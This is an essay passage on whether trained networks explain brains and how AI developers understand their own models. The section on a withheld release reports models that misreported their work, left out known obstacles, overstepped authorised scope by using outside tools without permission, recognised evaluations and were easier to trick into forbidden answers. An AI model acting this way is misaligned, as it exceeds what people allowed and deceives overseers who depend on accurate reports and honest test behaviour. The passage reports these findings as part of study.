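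For example, some cells in a salamander's retina respond to a moving object as if they anticipated where it was going, which makes up for the delay in processing the image. Researchers trained networks from scratch to predict the cells' activity. The predictions were useful because researchers then studied the networks' units to find out how the networks made them. According to Linsley and colleagues, this led to mechanistic explanations of the anticipation and of the cells' response when an object suddenly reverses direction.

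For a network to explain a brain or behaviour, it has to resemble the real system in the relevant way. Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested whether accurate prediction guarantees that resemblance. As Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes, they generated artificial data from a process they had chosen, so they knew the right answer, and fitted flexible models to the data. In their 2020 paper, they reported that some of the models that best predicted new data were among the least like the process that generated it.

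This can happen because a wrong feature may barely reduce a model's predictive accuracy. For example, a model may include an extra stable state that the system would almost never enter. The extra state hardly affects the predictions, and by chance may even improve them slightly on a particular dataset.

Engel and Genkin addressed this by fitting models to different samples of the data and keeping the features the models shared. Real features should appear in every sample, whereas features that come from noise should vary. This method recovered the correct process from the artificial data.

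They developed the method partly because of a dispute about how neurons behave during decisions. When researchers average a neuron's activity over many trials, it often rises gradually before an animal makes a choice, which suggests that the neuron is accumulating evidence. But the average would also rise gradually if the neuron jumped from 10 to 50 spikes a second at a different moment in each trial. A 2015 study supported jumps, but the dispute continued for years. Engel's early results with real recordings fitted neither view.

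Engel and Genkin's method is clearly better than choosing the best predictor, but it removes only the mistakes that vary with the noise. If every model in the family leaves out the same thing, their results can match and still be wrong.

### Centaur

Psychologists face the same problem with models of behaviour. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model they proposed as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, in *Nature*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each entry in Psych-101 describes an experiment in words and then records everything one participant did in it. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

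Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the choices made so far. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' models did, and it also worked for altered versions of the experiments. After the extra training, its internal activity matched human brain scans more closely.

Critics soon found weaknesses in Centaur. Serre and Pavlick cite one group who found that it often behaves differently from people in well-known experiments. Another group found that it sometimes predicts choices accurately without information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices.

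Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines and repeats her last choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, even though it includes nothing about the money the machines pay out. Serre and Pavlick call such strategies fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making. That seems too strong, because people do have habits, and a model that captures them captures something true about people. But this model doesn't capture how people use the instructions, so its predictions would fail once new instructions gave her a reason to switch.

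In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to interpretations of Centaur's success that rely on what they call the ascription fallacy, the assumption that a machine has human mechanisms because it produces human results. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to agree with people's choices, so this agreement is weak evidence about how Centaur arrives at its choices.

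They tested this on the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. A participant first chooses A or B. Each choice usually leads to its own pair of options, but occasionally to the other choice's pair. Suppose she chooses A, lands by chance on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. If she repeats what worked, she will choose A again. If she plans ahead, she will choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. People often do some of both, and psychologists can estimate the mixture from their choices.

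Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about the task without training them on it. These models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the extra training could also match the brain scans closely.

This shows that a good match on this task is no reason to single out Centaur as a model of the mind, but not that Centaur makes decisions differently from people. We learn less from the comparison about Centaur's main strength, which is that one model works across so many experiments. Even if no simple shortcut would work in all of them, as a defender could argue, a large language model has room for many shortcuts and could predict the experiments well by using a different one in each.

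In Rajpal (2026), *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, Pavlick says it is extremely unlikely that AI does exactly what people do, but also pretty unlikely that the two have nothing in common. She expects researchers to find a mixture of similar and completely different mechanisms, which seems reasonable.

### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that neuroscientists face a trade-off, in which more accurate models of what neurons compute give them less understanding. Her objection goes further than the earlier complaint that an accurate network may have the wrong mechanism, because it would apply even if researchers could write out everything the network computes.

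One of her examples is the method that Georgopoulos and colleagues used to estimate arm movements from the preferred directions of neurons in the motor cortex. Write each preferred direction as an arrow p of length 1. Subtract the neuron's baseline firing rate b from its current rate r, multiply the arrow by the difference, and add up the arrows for all the neurons:

P = Σ(r − b)p

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and each normally fires 20 times a second. If the first two now fire 30 times and the other two 10 times, the arrows add up to 20 to the right and 20 up, so the arm is moving diagonally. If the "left" neuron stops contributing, the total becomes 10 to the right and 20 up, and the estimate tilts upwards.

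Chirimuuta compares this with a trained network that David Sussillo and colleagues used for the same job in 2012. The network is more accurate, but no one can work through it in the same way. She argues that having its equations would not help much, because they would be nonlinear and contain far more terms. The simple method relies on assumptions that scientists know to be false, but she doesn't think a model has to be true to provide understanding. Her view is close to that of de Regt, who thinks intelligibility matters more than truth.

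In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that she confuses understanding a model with using the model to understand the brain. They accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand things like colour vision, and a difficult model can help them if they work to interpret it. Neuroscientists also combine what they learn from the model with anatomy, experiments and other models.

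They are right about this, and the salamander retina and one part of the Centaur paper are examples. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule got wrong, and used these to improve the rule. The improved rule predicted choices about as well as Centaur, but was still simple enough for a person to follow. The researchers improved the rule without working out how Centaur makes its predictions.

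A scientist who starts using a complex network can also keep using the simple method. Georgopoulos's arrows are as easy to understand as they were before Sussillo's network, and scientists can now use the network to see how much the arrows leave out.

But Crook and Kästner assume that interpretation is feasible, and Chirimuuta doubts this for the most complex models. If the brain's way of controlling an arm can't be summarised in a way people can follow, the accurate network will remain little more than a good predictor. The retina turned out to be simple enough to summarise, but researchers will have to find out about the rest of the brain case by case.

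### Answers without insight

Neuroscientists disagree about whether these networks will give them the theories they lack. At a workshop in New York in March 2023, Grace Lindsay proposed that people who study brains and people who study AI systems should form one field, which she called "neural systems understanding". She said neuroscience was over 100 years old and was not delivering. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is also optimistic, because the new networks can do the tasks that neuroscientists want to explain, and ranking the networks lets researchers choose between them. In 2019 he, Lindsay and many others argued that neuroscientists should explain brain function by a network's architecture and learning rule more than by its fine biological details.

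Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is much more worried in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026). He thinks understanding depends on compression, by which he means reducing many observations to a theory short enough to think with. AI models don't need to be short, and he fears that scientists who could not understand the brain will end up with a model of it that they can't understand either.

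Zador's main example comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the force acting on a planet, its answers made no sense as physics and implied different laws of gravity for different sets of data. Newton's law is a single formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r², that also applies to falling apples and tides. Zador concludes that nobody could have used the network to send a rocket to the moon.

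He overstates the history a little when he says that predictions barely improved after Newton replaced the ancient system of circles within circles, since Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627 were already far more accurate than the older ones. The experiment also shows only that this network had not learned a general law, and another might do better. Still, it shows that a network can predict accurately from data that follow one simple law without having found that law.

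Zador also admits that the public may not care about understanding. He expects people to be satisfied if accurate predictions lead to drugs and to stimulation that stops seizures. Hayden similarly said that successful treatment would make understanding less important.

Lindsay and Zador are partly talking about different kinds of explanation. Zador wants to know what a circuit computes, and a network that predicts the circuit's activity may not reveal that. The networks that interest Lindsay and Kriegeskorte can help explain why a brain is organised as it is.

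Katharina Dobs and colleagues wanted to know why people have brain areas that respond mainly to faces. They trained a network with over 100 million parameters to recognise 450 kinds of objects and 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some parts of the network mainly harmed its recognition of faces, while disabling others mainly harmed its recognition of objects. Nobody had built in this division, so it can arise from learning both tasks. To check the idea, they trained a network on food, for which no one had yet found a specialised brain area. They found a division they had not expected, and other researchers later found areas in the human brain that respond to food.

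This doesn't prove that children's brains develop in the same way, because a network can show only that experience would be enough. Another reason for caution is that Lindsay's team found units in a network that responded only to particular objects but played no part in its ability to recognise things. Dobs disabled units as well as recording them, which tested whether they mattered to the network's performance. Her explanation, which is short enough to satisfy Zador, is that a system that has to do two different tasks well may devote separate parts to them.

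## What the makers of a trained system know about it

Dobs could explain why her network handled faces and objects separately because she had decided what to train it on. Most makers of trained systems have plenty of this process knowledge (how they produced the system) but often have much less product knowledge (how it works).

A bridge designer has both. She knows how the crew will put the bridge up, and she can also say how much weight each beam carries and what would happen if one of them rusted through. A chicken breeder may have only process knowledge, though it can be quite exact. If he breeds only from birds that are heavier than the flock average by an amount S, their offspring should be heavier than average by about

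R = h²S

Here h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in weight that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If it is 0.4 and the parents are 200 grams above average, the next generation should be about 80 grams heavier. The breeder can use this formula without knowing any of the genes involved. But it does not predict side effects, and breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also got many birds with leg problems.

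Alan Turing expected the makers of learning machines to be in much the same position as the breeder. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to write that much, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

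This was mostly a guess. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also compared the search for a good child program to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

### A circuit without a designer

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used selection of this kind to produce an electronic circuit for telling apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

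Telling the two tones apart is trivial with a clock, because a circuit can time each cycle. Thompson's circuit had no clock, only a ten-by-ten square of cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell is a small logic unit connected to its neighbours, and 18 bits of memory set what it does and where its signals go. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells could not distinguish the tones alone.

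The selection procedure was simple:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which described a circuit.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The more the average voltage differed between the two tones, the higher the score.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents picked at random, with better odds for higher scores, usually by splicing two strings together. It also flipped a few bits.
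4. It then repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

The best random circuit put out 5 volts whatever the tone. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. But he needed process knowledge to set up the run. His earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the output counted as high or low, which did not reward slight improvements.

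He then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. About half of the cells and wires lay on a connected path to the output. Next, a program fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Several of these had no connected path to the output. One did not send its own signal to any neighbour, yet fixing it badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected those next to them through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

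Thompson knew all 1,800 bits and could do any experiment he liked, so his difficulty in understanding the circuit did not come from secrecy or lack of access. The engineer with the adding circuit understands it partly because she can treat every wire as 0 or 1. Designers make sure this works by dividing a chip into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another. Thompson's procedure rewarded only the score, so the transistors did not have to behave like switches. Predicting such a circuit's behavior on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. The 1,800 bits did not fully describe the circuit either, because the best string's score fell by about 7 percent when he loaded it into another part of the same chip.

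So designers get their product knowledge largely by keeping to designs they can follow.

An online essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, uses the circuit to argue that a mechanism can be hopelessly obscure even when its function is easy to reproduce. The essay is unfair to Thompson in saying that nobody tried to understand the circuit in the original paper, but its argument is sound. Any electronics student could build a tone detector with a clock. Thompson understood well how to tell tones apart in general, but had no explanation for the peculiar way this circuit did it.

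### Can the recipe replace an explanation?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose that we settle for understanding a network's architecture (its layout), its goal (the error to reduce) and its learning rule. Students can learn all this in a course, and a programmer can write it in fewer than 100 lines of code for a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

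They doubt that the weights can be described briefly, because some tasks can be compressed into a few rules and others apparently can't. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found similar rules for the board game Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Recognising objects also takes a lot of miscellaneous knowledge, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress networks that sort everyday photographs below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not interpret even those numbers.

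Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain can't be summarised this way, because every cell may be different and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They allow that someone may eventually find a compact description of a trained network.

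An engineer who knows the training recipe can explain that training succeeds because each step tends to lower the error. The engineer can also predict that the same code, given labelled X-rays instead of photographs of pets, will probably learn something about X-rays. Someone who had only the finished weights could explain and predict much less.

But the recipe doesn't explain why the network gives a particular answer. Suppose a tiny network labels photographs of cows and camels using two inputs. The input s is +1 for a cow-shaped animal and −1 for a camel-shaped one, and g is +1 for a grass background and −1 for sand. The output is w₁s + w₂g, and the network answers "cow" if the output is positive. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so s and g are always equal. The network is trained to output +1 for cows and −1 for camels.

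Since the two inputs are equal, both weights receive the same correction at every step. The difference between them therefore never changes, and training ends when they add up to 1. The result depends on the random starting weights:

| | Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Trained weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for a cow on grass | Output for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9, −0.3 | 1.1, −0.1 | 1.0 (cow) | 1.2 (cow) |
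| Network B | −0.3, 0.9 | −0.1, 1.1 | 1.0 (cow) | −1.2 (camel) |

Both networks have the same architecture, goal, learning rule and training photographs, and both label every training photograph correctly. Yet B relies on the background and calls a cow on a beach a camel. Knowing the architecture and training, we can explain why both learned to label the training photographs, but we can't predict what either will do with the cow on the beach. We can find that out by looking at the weights if there are only two, but not if there are billions.

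The code, the data and the starting weights together determine the trained network, at least if the computers do their arithmetic identically each time. But for a large network, the only known way to get from these to the answer is to train the network and show it the picture, which is an experiment and doesn't explain the answer.

Knowing how a system is trained doesn't always let its makers predict what training will achieve. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but then it suddenly began to get new ones right. Researchers now call this effect grokking and have tried to explain it with theories of the learning process.

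*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience (2015)* considered artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training history are known, but left open what it would mean to state an understanding of one. Lillicrap and Kording later answered that understanding such a network means understanding how to make it. Someone who knows how the network was made can predict the effects of certain changes to its training, so they have a real understanding of the process. That knowledge usually isn't enough to predict the effects of changing the finished network.

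### What developers learn by testing

Developers of large language models know more about their models than would fit in 100 lines of code. They choose the architecture, data and learning procedure, and they know before training how many weights the network will have and how much computing power they plan to use. They also decide what kinds of answers to reward in the later stages of training.

The makers of a trained system learn how it behaves by testing it. AI companies publish many of the results in documents called system cards. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026)* covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, how often it makes things up, what it tells users when its search tool is broken, and whether people can trick it into doing what it should refuse. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also ran some tests. OpenAI had trained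 the model to do well on several of these measures, but still had to check whether the training had worked.

Developers have to test a model to learn even basic facts about it, such as how dangerous it could be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling risky capabilities, has two cybersecurity thresholds. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches the higher one, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

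Both conditions describe what the model achieves rather than how, so nobody can check them by reading the training code. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on September 1, 2026, and in October said that the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra also met the threshold. Ordinary skills can't be checked by reading the training code either. Terra solved 50.3 percent of the tasks on a test for coding agents, but nobody at OpenAI programmed that score into the model.

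*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate evaluations for different levels of biological, cyber and self-improvement capability. The newsletter author thezvi quotes its conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, and calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate ones. But if only testing can establish that a model is Critical, the company may have trained one before it knows. Testing unfinished versions during training would shorten this delay but not remove it.

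### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less truthful with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it also stayed within its authorised scope less reliably, going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

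Jain said that keeping a model within its scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Training it to persist may have made it overstep, much as selection for fast growth gave chickens bad legs, but OpenAI had not established this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate what had caused the regression. OpenAI's staff had chosen the training procedure and had every weight of the model, but when they found the fault they did not yet know its cause.

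Turing thought that an experimenter could improve on natural selection, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it. A developer who doesn't know the cause can still adjust the training and test again, as a breeder would.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and it adjusted when they refuse.

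### Engineers test bridges too

A developer could reply that all good engineers rely on testing. Aircraft makers test whether a wing can hold one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Drug companies run trials because nobody can work out from a molecule's structure whether it is safe. Anaesthetists gave ether for generations based on experience. OpenAI's tests also worked, since they revealed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

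Testing is not in itself a sign of ignorance, but people learn more from a test when they know how the product works. When a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in 2006 just short of the required load, the engineers could work out where to strengthen it because they knew how it carried its load. They also know, without a separate test, that a wing that holds 1.5 times the expected load will hold 1.2 times.

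Some systems can't be predicted just by observing what they do. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. Turing could have worked out the reply because he had written the program.

Thompson's circuit was much more reliable. Although he had selected it using only two tones, it gave a steady 5 volts for everything above 4,500 cycles a second and a steady 0 volts for everything below 1,600. It worked throughout the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside that range. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, though he admitted that he could not try every combination. Broad testing can make up for much of what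 a maker doesn't know about a product, if the maker knows which conditions matter.

It is difficult to make tests of a language model resemble normal use, because people use it for almost anything. Even tests that do can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. The chance that 10,000 random test tasks all miss the fault is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, the harm will occur about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds of finding the fault by choosing tasks likely to cause trouble, but they need some idea of which tasks those are.

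Unlike a wing, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Some of Volkswagen's engineers already knew, because people at the company had put the software there. If training produces something similar in a language model, its developers will have to discover it by devising tests that the model doesn't recognise or by examining what happens inside it.

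## Working out how a finished system works

Looking inside a finished system only helps if researchers' methods can find the explanation and researchers can tell when they have found it. They can check this by trying the methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

### Neuroscience on a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the casing from several of these chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Their wiring diagram was so accurate that a simulation based on it could run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the voltage on every wire at every moment and,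 like Thompson with his evolved circuit, do any experiment they liked.

Unlike Thompson, they already knew how their system worked. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Some of these parts, called registers, store numbers, and another part does arithmetic on them. The arithmetic part contains adders much like the engineer's, built from simple logic gates that each consist of a few transistors. A good method should lead a researcher towards this description.

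Neuroscientists study animals while they do something, so Jonas and Kording needed behaviours for the chip. They used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip ran only the first ten seconds of each.

They started with the wiring, using an algorithm they had designed to sort neurons into types by their connections. It produced sensible groups on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. For example, the transistors in one group mostly stored information, while those in two others mostly reversed a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

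Next they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that only one game needed do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, and none of them is specialised for a game. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

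The engineer's calculator shows how this mistake can happen. Suppose one shop has only even prices and another has odd ones too. If someone cuts the wire that takes the carry out of the first column, some of the second shop's bills will be wrong. The first shop's will still be right, because that carry occurs only when two odd numbers are added. An observer who knew only which bills were wrong might think the wire was there to serve the second shop.

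Jonas and Kording also treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, as some neurons are. None of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably just varied with the stage of the game.

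In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation. The researchers then tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but when the chip was running Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

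Finally, they used a standard technique to reduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals matter, but someone who discovered them would still not know what the processor does with the numbers it reads.

None of these results was simply noise, but the methods failed because they described single transistors, pairs of transistors or averages. An explanation of the chip describes parts made of smaller parts, and many of these are used for every game. Starting a game also involves many different operations, so no single one stood out.

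### Was it a fair test?

An obvious objection is that chips are unlike brains. A neuron typically has thousands of inputs while a transistor has very few, and brains evolved while engineers designed the chip. If brain areas are more specialised than transistors, removing a brain area may also reveal more than removing a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from the chip, but they point out that it is easier to study in most respects, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and no hidden connections. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks neuroscientists mainly need more data. It is a weaker argument against any particular method, because a method could suit brains and not chips.

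The three games were also a poor choice of behaviour. If the chip had run a program that only added numbers, removing transistors would have pointed towards the adder. Jonas and Kording say this too, though they doubt that neuroscientists can often find a task that uses only one function of the brain. They also acknowledge that they left out newer methods, including some that might detect parts within parts. A theory would also have helped them, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them. Bergman had a theory when he destroyed the subthalamic nucleus in monkeys to test a model of Parkinson's disease.

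The study shows that a method can produce results much like those from real brains and still reveal very little about how a system works. Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, which leaves open whether they could work it out from the outside with other approaches.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have the same complete access to trained networks as to the simulated chip. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these networks compute internally and how they do it. Their clearest successes have been with very small networks.

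Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around so that 112 + 1 is 0. The network was a small transformer, the type used in language models, with about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

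By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several dials. On dial k, the number n is at an angle of

360° × kn/113

so 113 is always in the same place as 0. This network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, which is the clock method that Zhong and colleagues later compared with the pizza method.

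Take 60 + 80. The ordinary total is 140, so the right answer is 140 − 113 = 27. The network finds it like this:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. On dial 14, 60 is at 156.1°, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The number 80 is at 328.1°, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528.
2. It combines them using the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are about −0.56 and 0.83, the cosine and sine of 124.2°, which is where 27 is on this dial.
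3. It gives each possible answer c a score on each dial, the cosine of the angle between c and the combined position. An exact match scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from the five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The table shows the scores of three possible answers if all the dials count equally. In the real network some count more than others.

| Dial | Score for 27 | Score for 28 | Score for 35 |
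|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With dial 14 alone, the network could barely distinguish 27 from 35, because eight steps on that dial are almost exactly a full turn. The other dials separate the two numbers. The next-highest scores after 27's belong to 11 and 43, at 2.59 each.

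### How to test an explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation. Of the 512 units in the network's main hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial. When they replaced these units' activity with the formula's values, the network got just as many sums right, and the error that training reduces rose by only 3%.

They also found that removing any one of the five dials from the network's output made the error much larger, while removing the frequencies they thought the network didn't use did no harm. When they kept only the five dials, the error fell by 70%, presumably because the rest of the output was mostly noise. When they instead removed the sines and cosines of all five dials from the hidden layer's activity, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) that the network would get by treating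 every answer as equally likely.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right. They measured how much of the network's performance came from the dials at each stage of training. The dials started to develop after about 1,400 passes through the training sums, thousands of passes before the network got better at new ones. The sudden improvement came when training removed what remained of the memorised answers. But the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

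These tests suggest some questions to ask about a proposed explanation of any trained system:

- Does it correctly predict what happens when someone changes a part, including what stays the same?
- If someone replaces a part with a substitute that does only what the explanation claims, does the system still work?
- How much of the capability survives if someone removes everything the explanation leaves out?
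- Does it hold for inputs that the researchers did not use to find it?
- Can a person follow it?

A complete copy of the weights would do well on every question except the last. The idea of a Donkey Kong transistor is easy to follow, but it would mislead anyone who tried another game. The dials do well on all the questions, but only for one small network and others trained in much the same way.

Other networks may use other methods, such as the pizza method. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that one network can use several methods in parallel. These findings don't refute Nanda and colleagues' account, but that account may not apply to every network that adds, even if all the methods are versions of the abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues proposed.

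*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) goes further in one respect, because it describes a network so simple that researchers can work out by hand a set of weights that solves the problem. Like the engineer, they could then write a working network without training it.

The trainer, whose network adds ordinary numbers, also has some hope of understanding how it works. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez studied networks of this kind and found that they handle the digits in separate streams, with different methods for different positions. It adds that researchers are still much less able to explain how training produces these methods.

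It is unclear how to do the same for much larger systems. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of work by hand. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the mathematics behind the dials is specific to this kind of addition, so researchers cannot simply look for dials everywhere.

### Tracing a language model's steps

In a large language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. If so, a list of what each unit responds to would be hard to interpret, much like Jonas and Kording's list of transistors.

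Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces, works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers train a substitute for some of the model's units. It does approximately the same job using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
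2. For a particular prompt, they add corrections wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. They calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer, drop the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
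4. They change the corresponding activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the diagram.

For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram showed the two-step route, along with a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker, but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

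Lindsey and colleagues also had the model continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and suppressing or replacing them changed how the line ended. So the model had chosen a possible rhyme in advance. But they found signs of such planning in only about half the poems they studied.

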